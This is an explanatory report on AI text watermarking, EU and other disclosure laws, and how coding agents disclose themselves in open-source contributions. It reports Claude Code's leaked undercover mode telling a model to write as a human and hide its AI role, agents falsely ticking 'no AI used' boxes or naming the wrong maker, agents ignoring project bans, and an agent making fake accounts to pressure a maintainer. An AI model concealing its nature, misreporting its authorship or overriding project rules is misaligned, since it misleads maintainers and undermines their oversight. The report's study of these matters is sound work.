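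A provider can't avoid storage by rerunning its models to see whether they would have written the text. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, explains that this would wrongly flag too many people who write like the model and would cost too much to do for every check.

Watermarks also raise a privacy concern. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user or organisation, and the published SynthID-Text method embeds no information about either. But Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by which key matched. Without an audit, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was doing this.

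### Open-weight models and missing marks

All of these methods depend on the company that runs the model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The software that picks the tokens adds the SynthID or green-list mark, so the user can run software that doesn't. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, produced marked and unmarked text from the same open models for their comparison. A local program also needn't sign its files, and the model's maker has no copy of the output to search.

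This also affects text from companies that do mark their output, because a user can generate a text with Claude and then paraphrase it with an open model on a laptop. The open humanizing model that Wang and colleagues tested could be used for this.

A missing mark is therefore very weak evidence of who wrote a text. Anthropic lists many innocent reasons a mark might be missing, including short passages, translation, and text generated before a model supported marking. OpenAI's image checker gives an inconclusive result when it finds no signal.

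Suppose 300 of 1,000 contributions were machine-written and a maintainer could test for every company's watermark. If half of the 300 came from models that watermark their text and the tests found 40% of those watermarks, the maintainer would identify 60. Removing those 60 would lower the machine-written share from 30% to about 26% (240 of 940), assuming no false flags.

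## What do transparency laws require of an agent that sounds human?

Readers often can't detect a disguised text, and marks often don't survive rewriting, so several governments now require disclosure by law. The EU's requirement is in Article 50 of its AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

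The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. Anthropic is the provider of Claude Code, for example, and a newspaper that writes articles with it is a deployer. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers and have no duties under the Act. *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) gives students' homework as an example of such use. Article 50 therefore doesn't apply to students who use humanizers to hide AI coursework, though their schools' rules may. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

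Three of the duties in Article 50 matter for agents that write:

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| To inform people that they are interacting with an AI system (paragraph 1) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| To mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated (paragraph 2) | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| To label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest (paragraph 4) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

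The later date for older systems comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). A chatbot launched in 2025 had to identify itself to users from August 2026, but its provider had until December to mark its output. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, implies that the extension also covered the duty to label. The guidelines and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) limit it to marking. The difference no longer matters for new text, because all three duties now apply to both old and new systems.

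### The duty to inform

This duty applies when an AI system exchanges messages or actions directly with a person. Email counts, the system may write first, and a single message and reply are enough. The Commission expects an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A provider often can't know in advance whom its agent will meet when booking a table or handling someone's correspondence. In that case, the provider must design the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

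An AI label at the top of an email meets the disclosure requirement, but a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word like "assistant" does not. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or is likely to be confused.

Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission accepts this exception for code assistants sold only to professional developers, who have no reason to expect a human. Otherwise it wants the exception limited to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It says writing patterns can make an AI more or less obvious, so if a style instruction makes an agent sound human, its provider will find the exception harder to use.

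The duty also covers only direct contact with an AI. If an employee uses AI to draft a message, reviews it properly and sends it, the recipient is dealing with the employee. The Commission adds that the mere possibility of human review isn't enough. The duty therefore depends on whether someone properly reviewed the message, which the recipient can't see.

### The duty to mark

Providers must mark generated text in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. They do not have to mark source code (including its comments), very short outputs such as single words or captions, an agent's intermediate reasoning, or messages that only machines will read.

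Assistive editing is also exempt, so grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation need no mark. The Commission considers that editing falls outside this exception if it materially changes a text in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". A humanizer's output needs a mark under that test, since the tool's purpose is to change style. But one of the Commission's examples of text that needs marking is a rewrite that changes "style, structure and meaning", so a humanizer company could argue that its tool is exempt because it changes only the style. That argument would be hard to sustain for most of the commercial tools that Wang and colleagues tested, which often changed numbers and names as well.

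The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted a voluntary code as a way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page. Other providers and deployers have to show that their own measures are adequate. The code was written by independent experts, and Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, ask the following for text:

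- **Files that can carry metadata** need a signed record as well as a watermark.
- **Plain text** needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.
- **Stored copies of outputs** are optional, and a provider can't rely on them alone.
- **Forensic detection**, which looks for signs of AI in text that has lost its mark, is also optional, because it was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements.

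Pangram and GPTZero do forensic detection, inferring from a text whether AI wrote it, but the code concerns a provider recognising its own system's output. The drafters therefore don't accept such inference as a substitute for marking the text.

The 200-token threshold doesn't quite match the Commission's guidelines. Freshfields reads the code as exempting all text below that threshold, but the guidelines exempt only much shorter text, such as captions. A provider that hasn't signed the code takes some legal risk if it leaves a 150-token email unmarked.

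The code's biggest concession is on who can test for these marks. The guidelines require providers to make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. For watermarks in plain text, however, Bontcheva and colleagues let signatories restrict access to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, researchers and universities, until the technology is more reliable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current restrictions follow this pattern. A university could probably get a suspicious essay checked, but a maintainer reviewing a pull request alone isn't on the list.

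Signatories must make their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a signal in the content that points to the right detector. Readers may then no longer have to try each company's detector separately.

### The duty to label published text

The duty to label covers text that is open to a large, indefinite audience and meant to inform it about a matter of public interest. The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, health, consumer safety, science and culture. The duty covers an article comparing the effects of diets on a disease but not a fantasy novel. It also does not cover private correspondence or a company's internal pages, because they are not "published".

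A deployer doesn't have to label the text if someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, review by another AI system and approval at a glance don't count. The name or role of whoever is responsible, and their contact details, should be easy to find.

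A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by a model without telling readers, if an editor has checked it and the paper takes responsibility for it. This exception no longer applies if somebody uses AI to reword the article after the editor has approved it.

### Three cases

The table shows how the duties apply when an agent emails a stranger, an agent opens a pull request under a person's account, or someone publishes a humanized article.

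| Case | Inform | Mark | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a stranger | Yes, unless a person properly reviews and sends it | Yes, if long enough | No, it is private correspondence |
| Pull request under a person's account | Yes, if the agent submits it or replies by itself | Not the code; the description if long enough | Normally no |
| Humanized article | No, reading an article isn't an interaction | Yes, both the original model's output and the humanizer's | Yes, if it concerns the public interest and no one has properly reviewed it |

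Suppose a company's AI sales agent emails a stranger in a warm, casual voice and signs itself "Anna". Its provider has to make it disclose that it is an AI and which company it acts for, and the signature discloses neither. A salesperson's approval of each message wouldn't excuse the omission if she approved 400 in ten minutes, because 1.5 seconds per message isn't proper review.

The pull request is harder because the account belongs to a real developer. Maintainers who see her name will assume they are dealing with her, so the AI isn't obvious. If she reads the agent's change and submits it herself, they are dealing with her, and the duty to inform doesn't apply. If the agent opens the pull request and answers review comments while she sleeps, it is interacting with the maintainers directly, even though the pull request may look identical. The Commission lists coding agents that can do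 this among the systems covered.

An attribution trailer could serve as the disclosure, but it may be too easy to miss. The Commission doesn't accept information that people can easily overlook under normal conditions, so a sentence at the top of the description would be safer. Maintainers can already see from the account name whom the agent acts for. The duty to mark adds little, because code is exempt and many descriptions are shorter than 200 tokens. The duty to label rarely applies, because a description of a bug fix is public but isn't usually meant to inform society at large.

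Suppose a health website has a model draft an article on diet and disease. An editor checks it, then a colleague runs it through a humanizer before publication. The editor's approval no longer covers the article, so the site has to label it or have someone check it again. This rule makes sense because rewriting can introduce errors that the editor never saw. If the editor checks the text after humanizing, the site needs no visible label, however human the article sounds.

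The humanizer's provider has its own duty to mark the rewritten text and make it detectable, even if rewriting removes the original watermark. This duty also covers providers outside the EU that sell the tool there. A provider that promises EU customers undetectable output therefore appears to be advertising a breach, unless the assistive-editing exception applies.

The code also bars signatories from selling or promoting tools for circumventing machine-readable marks, but it binds only the organisations that sign it. Signatories' terms of use must prohibit tampering with metadata marks, though this clause does not cover watermarks.

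### Is a style instruction enough to break the law?

Article 50 does not forbid an AI system to sound human, so a user does not breach it by telling an agent to write plainly and drop its stock phrases. Telling the agent to omit the disclosure or claim to be a person can lead to a breach of the duty to inform, but the breach is the provider's, because the provider must design a system that keeps people informed, whoever uses it. A setting that lets users turn off the disclosure to strangers would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

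Responsibility therefore depends on each party's role:

- **The company that trains the model** has no Article 50 duties for the model alone. If it also offers a chatbot or agent built on the model, it is the provider of that system.
- **A company that builds an agent on someone else's model** is the provider of the agent, even if it uses it only in-house under its own name. The "Anna" company would be in this position if it built its own sales agent.
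- **The author of a style file** probably owes nothing. Open-source AI systems do have to comply with Article 50, but the Commission excludes open-source components that aren't AI systems themselves. A file of rules like Chen's *Humanizer* looks like such a component, though the Commission doesn't discuss skills.
- **A professional user** is responsible for labelling published text, but not for informing the people an agent contacts. The employer is the deployer if an employee is using the system for work.

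If a business buys a compliant email agent and strips out its disclosure, the vendor may have met its obligations under the EU AI Act, and the business has no duty to inform under Article 50. A sales email from an invented person could still break EU consumer law, which, as the Commission points out, separately prohibits misleading commercial practices. An unpaid contributor who hides an agent behind a GitHub account isn't selling anything, so the project's own rules matter more there.

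### China, California and South Korea

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. Services must add visible labels in specified situations and put hidden ones in file metadata. The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Regulators punish breaches under other laws. A user can ask the service for a copy without the visible label, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. Unlike the EU's duties to inform and mark, the Measures apply to people who remove labels.

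California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. Providers and the companies that license their systems must preserve these disclosures, and starting in 2027 a later amendment bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data. An ordinary user who removes a disclosure does not violate the act. The state's older bot law covers text. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A sales agent posing as a person in a website's chat could violate it, but an agent that hides that it is an AI to get a bug fix accepted would not.

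South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to indicate that its output, including text, is AI-generated. As passed, the Act doesn't make it an offence for a user to remove the label.

### Enforcement and proof

The authorities have had little time to enforce Article 50, because the duties to inform and label have applied for only four months and the duty to mark has applied to older systems only since 2 December. National market surveillance authorities do most of the supervising. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own model, so it would be responsible for Claude Code. Anyone can file a complaint.

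The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A humanizer start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000, which may not deter it much.

Weak detection is a limited obstacle to checking whether providers meet their duties, because an authority can generate the text itself and so already knows that a machine wrote it. To check whether an agent tells people that they are dealing with an AI, the authority can have it write to a test inbox and read what arrives. To check marking, it can generate 100 long texts with the provider's own system and run the provider's own test on them. A poor result after paraphrasing would be harder to act on, because the Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

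Breaches of the duty to label are much harder to prove, because an authority starts from a published text of unknown origin. Testing a large number of texts can still provide evidence. Suppose a website has published 2,000 articles, all written by a model and disguised as effectively as the recent abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test, where Pangram missed 96.6%. Pangram would flag about 68 of them. If people had written all 2,000, it would flag 0.2 on average, based on its false positive rate of about 0.01% on web pages. Even if its false positive rate for this kind of writing were 1%, it would flag only about 20. A detector that misses nearly all disguised text can therefore give an authority good reason to investigate a site, though it can't show which of the unflagged articles are machine-written.

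Some flagged articles may not need a label. Light AI editing can trigger a detector, but minor polishing of a human-written article doesn't have to be labelled. An article also doesn't need a label if an editor has checked it, and the flags can't show whether that happened.

Evidence of whether anyone reviewed the articles has to come from elsewhere. If one editor approved 300 articles in an eight-hour day, she had 96 seconds for each, too little to check the facts in most of them. Staff could testify, and the publishing system's history could show that someone changed a text after approval. False facts and invented sources would also help. But Bontcheva and colleagues only require signatories to identify who is responsible and describe how review is organised, not to document the review of individual texts, so it may be impossible to disprove an editor's false claim that she checked a particular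 article.

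## Do agents disclose themselves when a rule or a person asks?

Many open-source projects require contributors to disclose when they use AI. When an agent does the work, the tool can add that disclosure automatically, the model can write it, or the person whose account submits the change can add it by hand.

### Trailers that tools add by default

Claude Code signs its work unless a user tells it not to. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, by finisky, reports that it normally adds a trailer to each commit naming the Claude model as co-author, and a footer to pull request descriptions stating that Claude Code generated them. One version of the footer includes statistics on how much the model contributed. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool also adds a co-author trailer by default, as one user pointed out in a Hacker News discussion started by d4rkp4ttern.

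Both tools let users switch the trailer off with one setting, and some people do so for reasons other than hiding AI use. One commenter's company builds features on Claude Code and replaces its signature with the company's own. Another keeps the trailer in projects that Claude maintains almost alone, but leaves it out when he found the bug himself, asked Claude for the fix and checked the result. Several commenters consider the trailer an advertisement, like "Sent from my iPhone" at the end of an email, and would accept a plain note that AI generated the code.

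A trailer can also be missing when nobody meant to hide anything. The tool adds it to commits that the agent makes, so code that the agent writes but a developer commits has no trailer. When there is a trailer, it doesn't show whether the model wrote one function or the whole change.

### Undercover mode

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the company had included an internal debugging file in a routine update, and this was its second such leak in just over a year. Within hours, developers found a feature called undercover mode, which removes the signatures described above.

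A public copy of the relevant file, *source dump of claude code*, shows how the mode works. It is included only in the build of Claude Code that Anthropic's staff use. For them, it is on unless the tool has confirmed that they are working in a listed internal project, and they can force it on but not off. When it is on, the model receives a list of things it must never put in commit messages or pull request descriptions. Much of the list covers company secrets, such as codenames, unreleased version numbers and internal project names, but it also bans the phrase "Claude Code", co-author lines and "any mention that you are an AI". The model must write commit messages "as a human developer would", and Anthropic doesn't tell it which model it is.

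finisky found that the functions that normally produce the trailer and the footer return nothing in this mode, whatever the user has configured, so leaving them out doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

People disagree about what the mode was for. According to comments in the file, it was meant to prevent leaks of codenames and other internal information, and several people in the Hacker News discussion accepted this. Anthropic's staff test unreleased models, and a trailer naming one would reveal it. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the mode may let Anthropic test advanced models. One commenter guessed that the company was using unpaid reviewers to evaluate its models.

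Others saw the mode as concealment. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, calling it "a one-way door". He thought hiding codenames was reasonable, but "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing". The free-software developer Joey Hess, writing as joeyh, announced in *banning all Anthropic employees* that his policies obliged him to bar all the company's employees and contractors from his projects. He argued that any project with a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors vouch for their right to submit the code, should do the same. He conceded that a full list of those people would be hard to get.

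The stated purpose explains only part of the list. The name "Claude Code" is public, and admitting that an AI helped reveals no codename. Anthropic also already had a way to sign work without leaking anything. finisky reports that the ordinary trailer falls back to a public model name when it doesn't recognise the model. That fallback would sometimes name the wrong Claude model, but maintainers would still learn that AI was involved. Removing everything may simply have been the safest default for engineers worried about leaks, but the effect on maintainers is the same.

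The mode makes the agent sound human and omit the AI's involvement. The account belongs to a real employee who can answer for the code, so the mode doesn't invent a developer. But an employee who used the mode in a project that requires disclosure would have broken that project's rule unless they disclosed the AI's involvement manually.

Anthropic has said little about undercover mode. Its statement on the leak blamed a packaging issue and human error, according to Axios, and did not mention the mode. The company did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. The magazine's description omits that the mode runs only for Anthropic's staff, so readers could easily conclude that Claude Code was disguising every user's contributions.

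### What agents do when a project has a rule

Undercover mode shows what a tool does when its maker tells it to hide. Agents might still be expected to disclose when nobody tells them to hide and the project asks for it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested this with a benchmark called RepoComplianceBench. They collected 455 rules about AI from 102 open-source communities and sorted them into four types:

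- **Refuse:** the project bans AI contributions.
- **Disclose:** contributors must say that they used AI.
- **Verify:** contributors must run certain checks first.
- **Hand off:** a person must do a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

The benchmark has 106 real, fairly simple issues from 49 projects. In each run, an agent received one issue and a copy of the project from before the issue was fixed, with the rules already in place. It had to commit its changes and fill in a pull request description based on the project's template. Every run stayed in a sandbox, so no maintainer received the results.

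A program checked whatever could be read directly from the record of the run, and a language model judged the rest. The model had to answer a short list of questions and cite evidence for each answer, and the researchers counted any uncertain answer as a failure. They calibrated its judgments against runs that two of them had labelled independently, and a later human spot check found no errors.

An agent counted as complying with a ban only if it said it was declining because the project does not accept AI contributions. In projects with a ban, GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without contributing, but none counted because it had failed to solve the task or abandoned it. An agent counted as complying with a disclosure rule only if it correctly named the company whose model it was.

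The researchers first ran each agent without help. If it broke the rule, they sent one message naming the exact clause and asking it to comply. The table shows the percentage of runs that complied without help, then the percentage that complied either at first or after that correction.

| Rule | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
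|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 → 23 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 7 | 0 → 13 |
| Disclose | 37 → 97 | 40 → 96 | 17 → 55 | 23 → 81 |
| Verify | 42 → 90 | 92 → 100 | 4 → 100 | 54 → 97 |
| Hand off | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 33 |

Most cells are based on 25 to 30 runs, and those in the hand-off row on only nine or ten, so small differences between cells mean little. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%.

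Without help, agents disclosed their involvement in at most 40% of runs where a rule required it. They usually had not seen the rule. Excluding rules in files that the tools load automatically, agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). In those 347 runs, 242 of the 248 violations happened without the agent opening the file. Most disclosures came from habit or were a response to something in the template.

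Two milder interventions had mixed results. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to a file that every agent loads at startup, reminding it that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. GPT-5.5's disclosure rate rose from 40% to 60%, but Sonnet's stayed at 37% and DeepSeek's fell from 23% to 14%. Quoting the rule in that file worked better, raising the rate to 77% for Sonnet, 76% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's rate was 20%, still slightly below its rate without intervention. The paper's introduction reports that a reminder, a quotation or a correction lifts disclosure to between 77 and 97%, but that range fits only some of the agents and interventions in its results.

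The gap between unaided and corrected agents matters a lot to a maintainer. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 contributions are machine-written. If agents disclose 40% of theirs, the maintainer can set aside 120, which leaves 180 machine-written contributions among the other 880, or about 20%. If agents disclose 97%, 9 remain among 709, or 1.3%. The calculation assumes that nobody removes the disclosure before submitting, which any user can do.

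In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026), the RepoNorm system gave agents each project's requirements for things like tests, documentation and changelogs. With a DeepSeek model, compliance rose from 34% to 49%. The study did not cover disclosure, but it suggests that agents fail to meet many of a project's requirements even when given them.

### Disclosures that are false

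Some agents disclosed AI use but named the wrong company. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as "Claude", "Anthropic Claude" or "Claude Code (claude-opus)". This is the main reason GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% after correction. A likely explanation is that public code contains many commits that Claude Code signed by default, so models trained on it associate AI disclosure with Claude's name.

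Yang and colleagues count these disclosures as violations. But a disclosure with the wrong name still shows that AI was involved, which is all some maintainers want to know. The 55% therefore understates how often GPT-5.3-Codex disclosed AI use. The wrong name matters more to anyone who uses trailers to count how much code each company's agent writes, or who wants to know a particular model's typical mistakes.

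The study proposes that the tool stamp its identity on the work, since the tool has access to the name of the model it is running and the model may not. Default trailers already do roughly this. But whoever controls the tool can also make the stamp blank, as undercover mode shows.

Some project templates have a box for contributors to tick if they used no AI, and some agents wrongly ticked it. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

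### Agents that contribute to projects that ban them

Agents complied with bans far less than with disclosure rules. Without prompting from the researchers, no agent declined to contribute. When the researchers quoted the ban at the start, only GPT-5.5 declined, in 3 of 30 runs. When they told agents afterwards to withdraw, Sonnet did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work, like adding a disclosure, and resist instructions that undo it. That fits the withdrawals, but it doesn't explain why agents that could read the ban before starting went ahead. A simpler explanation may be that the user had asked for a fix, and the agents gave that request more weight than a rule in the project's files. Yang and colleagues also argue that more capable models resist withdrawal more, partly because GPT-5.5 withdrew 0 of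 30 times and GPT-5.3-Codex 2 of 30, but chance could easily produce that difference.

The test is also somewhat harsh on the agents because it counts a finished set of commits and a pull request description as a submission. Outside a sandbox, a user could still read the ban and decide not to send them. It would be reasonable for an agent to prepare the change and warn its user about the ban, but these agents gave no warning in the great majority of cases. A user who hadn't read the rules would therefore learn of the ban from the maintainers.

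A ban also affects disclosure, because the maintainer can immediately close any pull request that an agent signs honestly. If an agent ignores the ban and leaves out the signature, the maintainer has only its prose, code and conduct to judge by.

### When a maintainer asks directly

An agent can easily miss a rule in a file, but it is unlikely to miss a question addressed to it. In Yang and colleagues' test, the closest thing to such a question was a checkbox declaring that no AI was used. The agents that ticked it answered falsely, although no one had told them to pose as a person. Each run ended when the agent finished its work, so the study doesn't show how those agents would have answered a maintainer who asked, "Did you write this yourself?"

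The leaked instructions for undercover mode also leave open whether an agent would disclose itself when asked. They cover commit messages and the titles and descriptions of pull requests, not replies to reviewers. They don't tell the model to deny being an AI, but a model told "Do not blow your cover" might well apply that instruction to its replies.

At least one agent has deceived a maintainer in conversation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real maintainer during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Because the agent was attacking the project, the case is weak evidence of how often an agent fixing an ordinary bug would lie about itself.

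When a maintainer asks whether they are dealing with an agent, an admission is strong evidence because a person has little reason to pose as one, but a denial is weak evidence because it may come from a model following instructions or a user who would rather not say. Even an honest answer about which model did the work is unreliable, because two of the four agents often signed as Claude.

### Why contributors stay silent

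People who switch the trailer off often expect disclosure to count against them. One Hacker News commenter said he left it out "because some maintainers are hysterical" about AI. Another suspected that Anthropic's own motive was to avoid ridicule of Claude when its code was bad. About a fifth of the project policies that Hora and Robbes studied discourage AI, and contributors who disclose using it in such projects can expect a refusal.

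Legal uncertainty gives people another reason not to disclose. Commenters disagreed about whether anyone owns the copyright in code that a model wrote, and one advised against documenting a legal risk you are unsure of. Another replied that this makes any later problem much harder to fix, because nobody will know which parts of the project the model wrote.

Reviewers have practical reasons to want to know whether AI wrote the code. One said he reviews AI code differently because it contains different kinds of mistakes, and another wanted to know which model wrote it so that he could look for that model's usual errors. But closer review also burdens the contributor, even if it is fair. One developer who dislikes veganism compared staying silent about AI use to frying a vegan's burger in bacon grease. He thought people might have bad reasons for objecting to AI code, but that nobody had the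 right to trick them.

A simple calculation shows how these costs interact with detection. Suppose a merged pull request is worth *V* to a contributor, and that maintainers accept a share *a_s* of contributions whose authors stay silent about AI and a smaller share *a_d* of those whose authors disclose it. If maintainers discover a hidden use of AI with probability *q*, and being discovered costs the contributor *C*, perhaps through a ban, then silence pays when

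$$(a_s - a_d)\,V > q\,C$$

Suppose maintainers accept 60% of contributions that hide AI use and 45% of those that disclose it. Hiding it then gains 0.15*V*, where *V* is the value of a merged pull request. If maintainers discover 90% of hidden uses, a penalty greater than a sixth of *V* makes disclosure the better choice. If they discover 3%, the penalty must exceed 5*V*. Pangram detected roughly 90% of text written to avoid a guidebook of AI habits and roughly 3% of text from a model trained on one writer's books.

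The acceptance rates in this example are invented, and the true difference could be smaller or vary greatly between projects. The example also leaves out contributors who disclose because they think it is right, as several commenters do. It still shows that a better disguise makes silence more attractive to a contributor who cares only about getting code merged. Harsher penalties can offset this only up to a point, since a contributor with a new account loses little when a project bans it. But if a project reviews disclosed AI contributions the same way as others, *a_d* rises to *a_s* and contributors gain nothing by staying silent, even if maintainers never discover a hidden agent.

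## How do open-source projects deal with contributions they cannot identify?

Maintainers often must decide how to handle a pull request without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it. Some judge only the code, while others also want to know who wrote it because they care about more than whether the code works.

On 5 June 2026 the open-source browser Ladybird stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders. *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026) explains that a substantial patch used to take a lot of effort, which maintainers treated as a sign of good faith. A contributor with an agent can now produce the same patch with almost no effort.

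Projects also have to consider whether they may legally use the code. The developers of QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, argue that nobody can honestly sign a Developer Certificate of Origin for AI output, because its copyright status is unsettled. The Linux kernel's developers accept AI-assisted code, but only a person may sign the certificate, and the contributor has to name the AI tool in a separate trailer. CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* describes both rules. If QEMU accepts an agent's code as human-written, the project has a false signature and no record of which code that signature covers.

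Security matters especially for browsers, which run code from any website, so an attacker needs to slip in only one hidden flaw. Kling points out that attackers have already spent long periods earning maintainers' trust in order to abuse it, and AI makes a convincing record of contributions much easier to build.

Maintainers also use reviews to teach. Projects set aside easy tasks, often under the label "good first issue", so beginners can learn how the project works. According to CodeNote, the compiler project LLVM bans AI on these tasks.

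### What it costs to review

If checking a submission takes *c* hours and a share *p* of submissions is worth accepting, each accepted one costs

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

hours of checking. The data-transfer tool curl used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, AI-generated reports cut the valid share from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. If a report takes two hours to check, finding one real flaw went from 12 hours of work to between 40 and 60.

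Afroz and colleagues also studied pull requests at 294 popular projects, using the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 to predict 2025. The projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than predicted, or 27,000 over the year, an increase of 6.8%. The share that maintainers merged was only 1% below the prediction overall, but 18% below it for people who contributed to a project only once.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025. The drop for one-time contributors, for example, could also mean that maintainers had become warier of strangers. These contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. The rest came from accounts that had contributed to the same project more than once, and those accounts could belong to trusted regulars using AI or to newcomers sending ten changes in an afternoon.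 Rules that apply only to someone's first pull request would therefore miss most of the increase.

The burden is also very uneven across projects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. It found 1,786 in only 76 projects, and two projects accounted for 42%. Many maintainers don't use such labels, so the true number is higher. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

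A sudden burst of pull requests can be worse than a steady increase. The CNCF, a foundation that hosts cloud software projects, describes a day when Kyverno's maintainers received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take five hours. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code.

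### Bans, disclosure and responsibility

Two studies have sorted the rules that projects adopted in response. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, looked through GitHub's 800 most-starred projects, found 37 with explicit rules on AI contributions, and followed links from those to 30 more. They grouped the 67 by their main approach:

- 14 projects (21%) prohibit AI contributions.
- 40 (60%) accept them under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing.
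- 13 (19%) apply the same quality standards whatever tool the contributor used.

The sample contains only projects with rules, so it doesn't show how common rules are. Hora and Robbes checked 1,000 popular projects and found that only 118 had an AI policy. Of those policies, 51% welcome AI and another 27% permit it. About half require disclosure, though that count includes Electron, a desktop app toolkit that only encourages it. Four projects say disclosure is unnecessary. The developers of goose, an AI agent, write that "it would be odd if you had not" used AI.

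QEMU's developers decline contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The rule covers suspected AI content, which matters because they usually can't prove it. A ban works if the contributor is honest or the maintainer recognises the agent. Otherwise the project has only the signature, which gives it someone to blame if a real person stands behind it. In the compliance tests described earlier, no agent declined to contribute without prompting. CodeNote describes bans mainly as cultural signals that make it more embarrassing to submit careless AI work.

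**Required disclosure.** The terminal program Ghostty asks contributors to name the AI tool they used and say how much of the work it did. Fedora, a Linux distribution, asks for a commit trailer when someone submits substantial AI-generated content unchanged. These rules depend on honesty, and even honest people can disagree about words like "substantial". Once a project asks for labels, an unlabelled pull request also looks like human work and may get a lighter review, even though agents often leave the label out.

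Disclosure rules can also conflict with each other. Contributors to the database library cfxdb have disclosure obligations, but cfxdb's *AI Contributors Policy* also forbids them to credit an AI as co-author. Claude Code's normal trailer gives that credit, so a contributor who leaves it on to be open about using AI breaks the policy.

The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a JavaScript bundler, lets contributors use any tools they like. They must read all generated code and text before asking for a review, and must be able to answer questions about it. The contributor "is always the author". Most of this policy still works when AI use is disguised, because the tests still run, the reviewer still reads the code, and the project can still refuse a change that is too large or that nobody asked for. However, the maintainer can't see whether a person read the code first, and human-sounding answers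 to review comments no longer show that anyone did.

AI Contribution Policies, a site that offers ready-made policies for projects to copy, includes one that forbids disclosure. Under *Human Responsible* (2026), contributors may use any tool in private but must write every description, comment and reply themselves. Maintainers may automatically close a pull request that mentions AI tools, on the grounds that disclosure doesn't make an unacceptable contribution acceptable. They may also close one on suspicion, without proof or explanation.

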